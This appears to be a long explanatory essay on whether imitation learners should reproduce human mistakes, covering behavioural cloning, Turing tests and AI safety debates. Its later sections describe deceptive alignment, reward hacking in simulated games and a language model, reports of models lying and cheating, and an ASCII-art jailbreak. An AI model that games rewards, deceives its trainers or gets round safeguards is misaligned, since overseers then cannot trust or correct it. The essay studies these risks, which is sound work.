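# Should an imitation learner copy its demonstrators' mistakes along with their skill?

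## What it means for a learner to copy a mistake

An imitation learner is a computer system that learns a task from recordings of others doing it. These demonstrators are usually people, such as chess players, drivers, or the writers of the text used to train a language model. People make mistakes, so the recordings contain mistakes. Anyone who builds such a system has to choose whether to aim for human-likeness or correctness. Human-likeness means closely matching what people do, including their mistakes. Correctness means doing well by a standard outside the recordings, such as truth, the law or winning the game.

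The choice of whether a machine should copy human mistakes is older than machine learning. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After a pause of about 30 seconds, the reply is 105621, but the right answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the discrepancy, and it could be a misprint, but 105621 is what a person gets by forgetting to carry the one from the tens column into the hundreds.

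Later in the paper, Turing considers the objection that the machine's accuracy at arithmetic would expose it. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". These would have to be mistakes that look human, such as forgetting to carry a digit when adding large numbers, rather than answering 12. Turing adds that a mechanical fault would probably show itself through an unsuitable choice of mistake.

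In that passage a programmer puts the errors in by hand, whereas an imitation learner picks them up from data. Another of Turing's examples comes close to this. He suggests that a digital computer could pass for a differential analyser, a calculating machine whose answers varied a little, by choosing its value of π at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The computer could print 3.14 every time, but to pass as the noisier machine it has to be wrong in the second decimal place 45% of the time. A table like this is a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Turing made up his probabilities, while behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, fits them to a record of what the demonstrators did.

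### How behavioural cloning works

The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) sets out the procedure. Someone collects demonstrations and cuts them into pairs, each consisting of a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that the demonstrator took in it. A neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ receives the situation and puts out a probability for every available action, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. A loss function then scores the prediction against the record. With the usual choice, cross-entropy, the penalty for one pair is $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. It is zero if the network put all its probability on the recorded action, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average penalty over all $M$ pairs as small as possible:

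$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} -\log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$$

When the finished system runs, it draws an action at random according to its probabilities, meets the next situation, and draws again.

The formula does not depend on whether $a_j$ was a good action. Instead, according to the textbook, behavioural cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally. If that were true, human-likeness and correctness would be the same target.

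Suppose a thousand people answer Turing's sum. Seven hundred write the right answer, 105721, and three hundred drop the carry. A learner that gives probability $p$ to the right answer and $1-p$ to the wrong one has an average loss of $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$. The loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it is about 0.61. At $p = 0.99$ it is about 1.39, which is worse than the 0.69 the learner would get by giving each answer a probability of 0.5. Training therefore pushes the learner towards $p = 0.7$, and a learner that reaches it and draws its answers from its probabilities will be wrong 30% of the time, the same rate as the demonstrators.

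In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) considered an idealised learner with unlimited data and complete freedom in what it can fit. When this learner minimises cross-entropy, its policy becomes the average of its demonstrators' policies. Its expected score is then the average of their scores, so it can't beat the best demonstrator unless someone alters its output afterwards.

More data doesn't stop the learner from copying mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that, for the same loss, an upper bound on the squared distance between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, even when the demonstrator acts partly at random. So if the demonstrator is wrong 30% of the time, the learner's error rate approaches 30% as $n$ grows.

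A designer can change how the system picks from its probabilities. The standard control is temperature, $\tau$, which raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $\tau = 1$ the learner samples from what it learned. At $\tau = 0.5$ the error rate in the example falls from 30% to about 16%, and near zero the learner always takes the most likely action and gets the sum right every time. This works like a majority vote among the demonstrators, so it depends on the majority being right. If six hundred of the thousand people had dropped the carry, a temperature near zero would have produced the wrong answer every time.

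Another drawback of low temperature is that it removes rare actions, including some that the task depends on. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained an agent for a shooting game, first on 95 hours of play from public servers and then on a small set of clean demonstrations by a strong player. The agent acts 16 times a second, and at any given instant the probability of firing, reloading or jumping seldom exceeds one half. An agent that always took the most likely option would therefore rarely shoot, so Pearce and Zhu had it sample those actions. They had it choose the most likely mouse movements, because sampled ones were jerky.

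### Kinds of mistake

All this treats "mistake" as one thing. The word covers at least four, and they behave differently under imitation.

A slip varies by chance from person to person and from moment to moment. The dropped carry is a slip in most adults, and so is a misspelling by someone who can spell the word. Kabbach (2025) points out in the philosophical essay *Normality and the Turing Test* that even the best speller sometimes errs through tiredness, distraction or a lapse of memory.

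A shared mistake is one that many demonstrators make in the same way in the same situation, like writing "seperate" for "separate". Chess players make many such mistakes. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) took positions that hundreds of players had faced and trained a network to predict whether a significant fraction of them would blunder. The network clearly outperformed the simpler methods they compared it with. People must therefore blunder more often in some positions than in others, because otherwise there would have been nothing to predict.

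Many people also break some rules deliberately, and speeding is the obvious case. According to the British government's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in free-flowing traffic in 2024, and 44% did on motorways, against 9% on single carriageways with the national speed limit. The counts don't show who sped on purpose, but inattention seems unlikely to explain rates of 43% and 44%. If we treat speeding as a yes-or-no choice, a cloned policy sampled at temperature 1 speeds on 43% of occasions on a 30 mph road. Near temperature zero it never speeds, but only because a slim majority of drivers obey the limit.

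Psychologists who study driving have long distinguished errors from violations. Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990), in *Errors and violations on the roads*, argued that the two may have different psychological origins and call for different remedies. *Understanding frustration triggers and emotional responses in driving situations* defines an error as the failure of a planned action to achieve what the driver intended, and a violation as a deliberate departure from practices that the driver believes necessary for safety. *Network models of driver behavior* objects that later researchers cite the 1990 paper as proof of two separate mechanisms, which Reason and colleagues had offered as a hypothesis. The distinction matters for imitation even if the mechanisms are not separate, because violations are deliberate. If a driver speeds on purpose, a learner that recovers the driver's intentions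 will recover the speeding too.

Finally, some actions only look like mistakes, because the demonstrator knew something that the observer doesn't. Suppose a driver on an empty road brakes on hearing a siren, but the recording has no sound. If a siren sounds in 2% of otherwise identical moments, the recording shows braking in 2% of them for no visible reason. A learner that copies this record perfectly, and also receives only silent video, will brake at random 2% of the time and fail to brake for 98% of the sirens. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) warns that learning from a perfect demonstrator can be disastrous when the demonstrator acts on perceptions that the learner lacks. To guard against this, Pearce and Zhu muted the sound and covered the on-screen radar when their expert recorded the clean demonstrations, so that the expert had roughly the same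 information as the agent.

All four kinds look alike in the record. Each is a situation paired with an action, and the loss applies to every pair in the same way.

### Inherited and added mistakes

A learner's mistakes also differ in where they come from. A mistake is inherited if the learner makes it because its demonstrators did, and added if the demonstrators never made it and it comes from copying them badly.

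Early versions of Pearce and Zhu's Counter-Strike agent made a clear example of a mistake that the learner added rather than copied. The network predicted mouse movement as a continuous quantity and was penalised for the squared distance from what the player did. Where players had a choice of two pathways, some went left and some went right, and the prediction that minimised squared error lay midway between the two. The agent therefore steered between the pathways, where no player had been going. Dividing mouse movement into a fixed set of steps and predicting a probability for each worked better, since a set of probabilities can represent "left or right" without averaging them.

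The random braking in the siren example also counts as an added mistake, even though the network fitted its data perfectly. Small added mistakes can grow once the learner acts for itself because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, its earlier actions determine which situations it meets later.

Turing made a related distinction between "errors of functioning", in which a fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended, and "errors of conclusion", in which a machine that is working properly outputs something false. An inherited mistake is an error of conclusion, because the learner is working as designed. Better engineering of the copying process can therefore reduce added mistakes but not inherited ones. Telling the two apart requires comparing the learner with its demonstrators in the same situations, because a raw error count includes both.

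### Training targets and acceptance targets

People who argue over whether a system "should" be human-like often have different targets in mind. They may mean the behavior that the loss rewards in training, or the behavior that a tester, buyer or regulator requires before accepting the finished system.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues made human-likeness the training target for a chess program. They asked "What move will a human play?" instead of the usual "What move should be played?". They also explain why the program has to make mistakes in the same places as people, and not only match their overall score. A person and a machine might each get 30 sums in 100 wrong and have no wrong answers in common.

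Turing's game tests whether a machine can pass as human but leaves open how it does so, which allows contestants to imitate human mistakes. Kabbach recounts that a program in the 1991 Loebner competition, a public Turing test held in Boston, used carefully calculated typing errors to fool a judge. *The Economist* responded by questioning the need for a machine that can't type.

In modern Turing tests, AI systems are still prompted to imitate human flaws. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people hold five-minute text conversations with a human and an AI system side by side, then pick the human. With only minimal instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was picked 36% of the time. This rose to 73% when its prompt described a 19-year-old who writes without full stops or apostrophes and does "not have expansive world knowledge". Judges who picked a conversation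 partner because it had made an error or didn't know something were among the most accurate. The prompt in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) includes an instruction to make occasional typos. People did make more of these errors in the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), with about twice as many spelling errors as the AI agents in the same chats.

It is hard to say how much of GPT-4.5's jump came from seeming to know less, since the persona also changed its tone, slang and message length. Kabbach argues that chatbots are unlikely to pass the test consistently, because their makers build them to be correct and Turing's test rewards being ordinary. That forecast has not done well. *Who are you?* (2026) describes language models as performing strongly on several tests of this type since 2023. Kabbach's reasoning has held up better, because GPT-4.5 was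 not human-like enough to win until someone asked it to be more ordinary. Kabbach also allows that developers could train a model to err, provided it made the mistakes that normal people make, which is also Turing's point about unsuitable mistakes.

The two targets can conflict. A language model's basic training rewards it for matching human text, but its users want true answers. A company might train a car to imitate human drivers, while a regulator expects the car to obey the speed limit.

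### Where people disagree

There are four main views on where to set these targets. The first is that a system should copy people completely, including their faults, because familiar human conduct is safer than anything a machine might do instead. The second is a more modest argument for human-like mistakes, which is that the people who work with a system can foresee and catch them. The third is that the learner should work out what its demonstrators were trying to do, and then do that without their errors. The fourth is that the learner should model human mistakes in detail, so that it can predict or explain them, but keep them out of its own actions.

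People disagree about whether learners really copy mistakes, since simply changing a temperature setting can remove some of them. Removing mistakes on purpose requires telling them apart from skill, and it is unclear whether anyone can do that reliably from a record of actions. People also disagree about whether a system becomes less safe when it departs from human conduct. Much depends on the system's purpose, since blunders can make a chess program a better sparring partner but driving mistakes have no similar benefit in a taxi.

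## The view that copying people whole keeps a system safe

Some researchers think that a powerful AI would be safest if it did what people do and nothing else. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend this view against the claim that an advanced imitator could wipe out humanity. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with that control would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Training rewards an imitation learner for being hard to tell apart from people, so a more advanced one should be less likely to behave that way.

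They contrast this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for outcomes instead of training it to match recorded actions. Such agents are "trained to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible".

The claim is only about extinction, so an imitator that blunders at chess or breaks the speed limit doesn't contradict it. Cohen and Hutter don't praise human mistakes, but their argument holds only while a system stays close to people, including their limits. They describe human planning as "not laboriously optimized, a bit lazy, pretty high quality", whereas an optimal planner would use every resource it could reach. In the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, the original poster says the point of imitating people is to get a planner that is "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive". A designer who corrects those traits as faults also loses the evidence for safety,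 because nobody has a record of how people behave without them.

### Arguments that a good imitator could still be dangerous

Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator would still be dangerous. In most of these arguments, some part of the program makes its own plans and takes control of the output.

Two arguments against this view come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. According to the Attention Director Argument (2008), predicting people well requires deciding what to think about. The part of the system that makes those decisions has a goal, accurate prediction, and almost any goal is easier to reach with control over the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that, in this part's experience, its choices have affected only the computation it belongs to. The simplest model that fits this experience is that its choices have no effect outside that computation,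 so it would have no reason to seek control of anything else. According to the Rational Subroutine Argument (2023), a system that can simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but reply that a planning routine only takes in a goal and returns a plan. It can work out which emails someone would send to get computers manufactured without sending them.

The Cartesian Demon Argument (2016), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a stranger possibility. A predictor that weighs many explanations of its data might include one in which intelligent beings elsewhere broadcast the data, so that the predictor comes to rely on them and then repeats a few well-timed errors that serve their interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that such beings would have to pick our world out of some range of worlds, and that the hypothesis that the data come directly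 from that range is simpler because it leaves the beings out.

Gwern Branwen's Character Destiny Argument (2022) describes an imitator of human text that comes to believe it is writing the origin story of a world-conquering superintelligence and continues the story. But a human author doesn't know how to conquer the world, so a good imitation of one wouldn't produce a working plan.

The Deceptive Alignment Argument, from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), describes a network containing a planner that imitates people during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter object that the original examples involve reinforcement learning. They add that in an imitator, such a planner would have nothing to do during training except approve the output of the part that imitates, and "A rock could do that." They therefore expect training to gradually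 remove the planner and put its capacity to better use. They concede that their argument is not conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

### A copy that plans better than people

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2019 that "achieve this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this as a person would". A learner that favours simple explanations might therefore learn to plan without human limits. For example, if the demonstrator plans only a few weeks ahead, the learner might plan with no such limit. It would then have copied the skill but accidentally dropped the shortcomings that made the demonstrator safe.

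Cohen and Hutter reply that the recorded actions rule out the idea that people plan optimally. If optimal planning means taking over the world just to be sure of success, nobody in the data has ever done it, and even very painstaking human work is easy to distinguish from it. The data could still fit a model in which people act like perfect optimisers in a few situations and like ordinary humans in the rest, but that model is more complicated than one in which they always act like ordinary humans.

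In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger calls an earlier version of this reply "a very good argument" but is not sure how decisive it is. The argument assumes that the learner weighs every hypothesis against all the data, but neural networks often seem to learn a general idea suddenly and refine it later. A network might learn to plan in this way, followed by "a dangerous window of time" before it plans "like a human, warts and all".

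That window seems less dangerous in behavioural cloning than it sounds, because during training the network's predictions only go to the loss function and nobody carries them out. It would be dangerous if someone deployed the system too early, or if the refinement never happened in situations that the recordings barely cover. The second possibility is harder to dismiss, because the recordings contain very few decisions by people with great power.

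### What it costs to improve on the copy

A designer might accept all this and still want a system somewhat better than its demonstrators. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out how much safety a designer gives up by building such a system with one design, the quantilizer.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines a quantilizer. Let $D(a)$ be the probability that a person would take action $a$ in the current situation, and let $U$ be the function the designer uses to score actions, which captures the goal imperfectly. The system keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the human probability, then picks one at random in proportion to $D(a)$. At $q = 1$ it purely imitates people, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes an optimiser that always takes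 the highest-scoring action a person might take.

The actions that survive have to share out all the probability, so each can become at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was:

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

So the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the human level. The main attraction of this bound is that it holds for every measure of harm, including harms the designer never thought of.

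If people in some job cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions and $q = 0.01$, the bound is $0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001$, or one in ten thousand. Given a million equally likely human actions, one of them catastrophic, the quantilizer keeps the 10,000 highest-scoring actions and picks one at random. In the worst case, the catastrophic action is among those 10,000, and the quantilizer picks it with probability one in ten thousand. An optimiser with the same list would take the catastrophic action every time if it had the highest score. If the designer lowered $q$ to one in a million, the bound would reach 1 and guarantee nothing.

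According to *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, no other strategy with the same limit on harm can do better. But the guarantee depends on some strong assumptions.

The imitator has to match the human distribution. If it takes the catastrophic action ten times as often as people do, the bound in the example rises from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand.

The guarantee also covers only one decision. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. With $q = 0.01$, a system that quantilizes three decisions in a row can make a sequence of actions a million ($100^3$) times as likely, which uses up the margin in the example. Quantilizing a whole plan at once avoids this, but the designer then needs to know how likely people are to follow each possible plan.

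The same arithmetic applies to milder corrections. Setting the temperature near zero can help a learner outperform its demonstrators when their slips cancel out. If 70% of people take an action, the learner then always takes it, which makes the action only about 1.4 times as likely as before. Over a hundred such decisions, the learner follows a sequence roughly $3 \times 10^{15}$ times as likely as it is for a person. That doesn't make the sequence harmful, but observing people no longer gives a useful limit on the harm.

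Finally, $U$ must not also leave out unbounded benefits that offset the harm it leaves out. Carey considers a designer who can't rule out such harm or such benefits, and knows only that the demonstrators do adequately on average. Carey proves that every strategy except exact imitation could then do arbitrarily badly. This is probably the purest case for copying people whole, because if we know that little about why people act as they do, any habit we correct as a mistake might matter.

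It is a worst-case result, and Carey's experiments suggest that the theory is a poor guide to ordinary cases. Carey gave learning agents a misleading reward in each of three simulated games. The reinforcement learners all exploited it. One parked a car on the right-hand hill because it was rewarded for being far to the right, one leaned a walking robot forward until it fell over, and one trapped a pinball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than these agents in all three games. Compared with pure imitation, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better in the walking game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee.

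### A near-copy can fail where the original doesn't

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He grants its main attraction, which is that it's easy to see why such a system wouldn't scheme to take over the world. But machines and people have different abilities, so a real system will only ever be a near-copy.

Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot can stack the blocks too, but needs ten seconds. It can also knock them over almost exactly as the person does. Because the person never stacks the blocks slowly, the best imitation by several natural measures of closeness is for the robot to fail every time, even though the designer wants it to stack them slowly.

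The original poster in *Just Imitate Humans?* replies that an imitator will still learn whatever human behavior it can. The poster adds that wanting it to just get the task done amounts to wishing for a safe general AI. I don't think this answers the problem of the block-stacking robot, which is useless whatever else one might wish for. But the example is better evidence that imitation is unreliable than that it is catastrophic. The robot does only what the person sometimes does, twenty times as often, so its expected harm is at most twenty times the person's, as with a quantilizer with $q = 0.05$.

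A designer would want to repair the robot, but doing so adds to the danger. Christiano suggests falling back on maximisation, for instance by having the robot maximise a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. The robot would then probably stack the blocks, but imitating people would no longer be enough to make it safe.

### Whether the safety is just weakness

In a 2024 forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, a commenter named Matthew agreed with the conclusion but thought the argument for it was weak. He argued that people have never taken total control of humanity because they couldn't, and that we have no data on what they would do if they could. He thought an imitator is probably safe because it won't be very powerful, but that relying on this is unsound in the long run, since anyone can make an AI safer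 by limiting what it can do.

According to a reply in the same discussion, someone given $10 million has little reason to take large risks in pursuit of $10 trillion, and a good imitator would share that attitude. People also tend to gain power gradually, so a sudden grab for it would be out of character. Matthew agrees that extra money brings diminishing returns, but would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted the $10 trillion even without the broad consent of others, provided they could get it and keep it. The gradual pace at which people gain power mostly reflects what they are able to do.

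Matthew seems right about the first half of Cohen and Hutter's argument, and their reply to Branwen openly relies on what a human author cannot write. The second half, that very few people would accept extinction, concerns motives and survives the objection, but it does little to rule out tyranny.

Weakness is also a less trivial safeguard here than Matthew suggests, because an imitator gets it from the same training that gives it its skills, without the designer having to add a separate restriction. But it lasts only while the copies are in roughly human circumstances. *Just Imitate Humans?* opens by asking whether a great many imitators, running much faster than people think, could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Even if every copy were perfect, such a population would have a kind of power that none of its demonstrators ever had.

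Some researchers doubt that safety depends so heavily on being like people. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith discusses the fear that training will give AI systems inhuman drives that become catastrophic as the systems grow more powerful. He takes this concern seriously but worries less than Yudkowsky does, especially about systems of intermediate ability.

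### Learning after the copying stops

People get better at their work over months and years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that a pure imitator can't reproduce this. An imitator with fixed weights can learn some things from the text in its context, but Byrnes thinks that years of human learning are far outside anything it can represent, "regardless of context size". If its developers add code that keeps updating the weights, the learning comes from that code and not from imitation.

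In one example, Byrnes uses AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose a network were trained on snapshots of AlphaZero as it rose from beginner to grandmaster, which is about 2500 on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength computed from game results. Byrnes is confident that the network, with its weights frozen, couldn't continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human player. The opposing view is that a better imitator could copy the process of learning as well as its results, and that nothing in principle prevents this. Nobody in the exchange cites a system that has done it.

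If Byrnes is right, the safety argument applies to a system that few people will want to leave unchanged. In another of his examples, a Pac-Man agent starts by imitating players who were kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind when it is trained further with reinforcement learning on the game score.

*Foom & Doom 2*, by Byrnes, makes a similar argument about language models. It offers admittedly made-up figures for the chance that a model produces a certain difficult proof: $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after learning to imitate text, and 30% after all the later training by reward. Imitation would then multiply the chance by $10^{47}$, and everything after it by only 300. Byrnes credits imitation for these models' mostly decent behavior, and expects reward for competence to erode it. Byrnes gives only thin evidence that this has happened so far, mainly reports from heavy users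 that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more.

### Reinforcement learning held close to an imitator

Developers of language models commonly try to get both benefits. They first train a base model to imitate text, and then train it by reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the base policy $\beta$:

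$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ is at most $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), from its human distribution. If the base policy gives an action zero probability, the penalty for ever taking it is infinite. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that this kind of training approximates a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

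This would be a strong safeguard if the base policy were the people themselves, but in practice it is a model of them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the difference matters. Imitation training teaches the model not to rule out things people do, but it can't teach the model to rule out everything people never do, because the training data doesn't fully determine what people would do in unfamiliar situations. Suppose nobody would ever press a certain button, but the imitator gives pressing it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent trained by reward could always press the button and diverge from the imitator by only $\log 1000$, about 6.9 nats. Its divergence from the people themselves would be infinite.

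Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis about the demonstrators has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and then predicts whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. If the twin's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Data from before the event can't lower the twin's weight relative to the original, because both make the same predictions until then. An agent trained by reward can therefore wait for the event and switch to the twin's behaviour while diverging from the imitator by about $\Delta$ bits, however safe the demonstrators were. $\Delta$ is small when the reward and the event are simple to describe.

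More data barely helps. As data accumulates, some simple events happen for the first time, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Nobody can run the idealised imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also tested an ordinary language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a teacher and another played a student, and the teacher earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The teacher had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward.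 The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its KL budget at the start, because the base model also predicts more silence once both sides have fallen silent.

With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher answered the student with silence only part of the time. Even so, GPT-3.5 rated the untrained base model's teaching above the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of transcript comparisons, and above the 20-nat teacher's in 89%. A 10-nat budget is enough for the teacher to always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence.

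An unhelpful silence is far from catastrophic, and Mixtral is weak by current standards. The experiment also does not test one step of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Still, it shows a trained agent finding a simple, inhuman behaviour well within its budget.

Cohen and colleagues would replace the base model with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the system uses the remainder as the probability of asking a person for help. If the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, a system that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda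 (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already proved that an imitator of this sort limits the probability of events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, while its requests for help rapidly become rarer. So far nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, or even approximate it well enough to test.

Copying people whole would also hold the system back, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In a forum discussion of their paper, one commenter suggests that wherever we can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another disagrees, and would happily reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps that no person would think of.

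## The view that human-like mistakes are easier to foresee and catch

People have had a long time to learn how other people make mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers because they slip up if they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb that needs surgery, and count the instruments afterwards in case one was left inside the patient. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that defences like these would also work on AI systems, to the extent that the systems erred as people do. On this view, a system doesn't have to copy people in everything, as long as it makes mistakes where and how its users expect.

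According to Schneier and Sanders, we can usually guess when a person will make a mistake. People err at the edges of their knowledge, and more often when they are tired or distracted. Their mistakes also cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often answer "I don't know". Language models, they say, make mistakes at seemingly random times and across all subjects, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Models also express as much confidence when they are wrong as when they are right.

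They see two ways to respond. Researchers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by using human ratings to penalise unintelligible mistakes more heavily. Or they could invent checks that suit machines, such as asking a model the same question many times in different words and combining the answers, which a person wouldn't put up with. With the first approach, raters can only penalise the mistakes they notice, so the mistakes that survive training may be the ones that people miss.

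Schneier and Sanders also admit that some of the models' odd behavior resembles people's. Small changes in wording affect a model's answers, as in opinion polls, and some models lose track of the middle of a long document. But models have also answered dangerous questions because someone drew the words as pictures made of typed characters, a trick that wouldn't work on any person.

### Building human limits in on purpose

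Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, had already proposed the more drastic step of making a general AI artificially stupid to keep it under control. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match human ability. Game developers do this when they make an enemy's first shot miss so that the player learns where the attack is coming from.

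Some of their limits apply to hardware. They consider more than 10 GB of storage unsafe because the AI could then carry something like the whole of Wikipedia. They would also slow its decisions to a human pace, with longer delays for more complex choices. Other limits are cognitive biases. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their plans, would spoil any attempt at a takeover. The spotlight effect, which makes people overestimate how many others are watching them, would make the AI behave just as well when no one is watching.

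Each bias is justified in only about a sentence, and several could easily backfire. Confirmation bias is on the list because the AI would keep finding reasons to believe that helping people is useful, but it would find reasons for a harmful belief just as readily. An AI that plans takeovers badly would presumably plan everything else badly too. The storage limit is also outdated, since a language model with 20 billion parameters fills 10 GB even at half a byte per parameter, and the leading models are far larger.

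Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that a general AI may be impossible to build under such constraints, and that their design offers no route to a safe superintelligence. They also argue that fully specifying the limits of human thought is at least as hard as passing the Turing test. Imitation learning avoids this problem because nobody has to write the limits down.

### Measuring whether two judges make the same mistakes

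Whether a system errs like a person is something we can measure. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency for this purpose. Two judges answer the same questions, and each answer counts simply as right or wrong. Their observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the fraction of questions on which both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate judges will agree often just by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement we would expect from independent judges with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$:

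$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$\kappa$ is 0 when the judges' mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 when the judges fail on exactly the same questions.

Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time. By chance, they would agree on $0.81 + 0.01 = 82\%$ of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, then $\kappa = 0.08/0.18$, or about 0.44. In a hundred questions, both are wrong on five, and each is wrong alone on another five. If one judge checked the other's work by answering the same questions, the checker would miss five of the other's ten mistakes. With independent judges, the checker would miss only one. In general, when both judges have error rate $e$, the checker misses a fraction $e + \kappa(1-e)$ of the other's mistakes.

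The measure has two weaknesses. It records which questions a judge gets wrong but not the answers given, so two different wrong answers to the same question count as agreement. Also, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out, a gap in accuracy limits how high $\kappa$ can go. If a person is right 90% of the time and a machine 99%, $\kappa$ can't exceed about 0.17, even if the person shares all the machine's mistakes. A very accurate system will therefore tend to look unlike a person on this measure.

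Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average $\kappa$ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. The networks were much more like one another. The $\kappa$ between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the primate visual system was 0.711.

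Some newer models make mistakes much closer to people's. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on identifying objects from 80 black silhouettes and compared their mistakes with those of ten people, whose average $\kappa$ with one another was 0.489. The people were less accurate than 34 of the models, but only four of those 34 reached the human level of consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 led this group, and the highest scores were between 0.54 and 0.59. The other 30 had a median of 78% of the human level. This is a single task with few images, and older networks already erred most like people on silhouettes. On the distorted photographs of *LAION-C* (2025), models scored between 0.15 and 0.45 with people.

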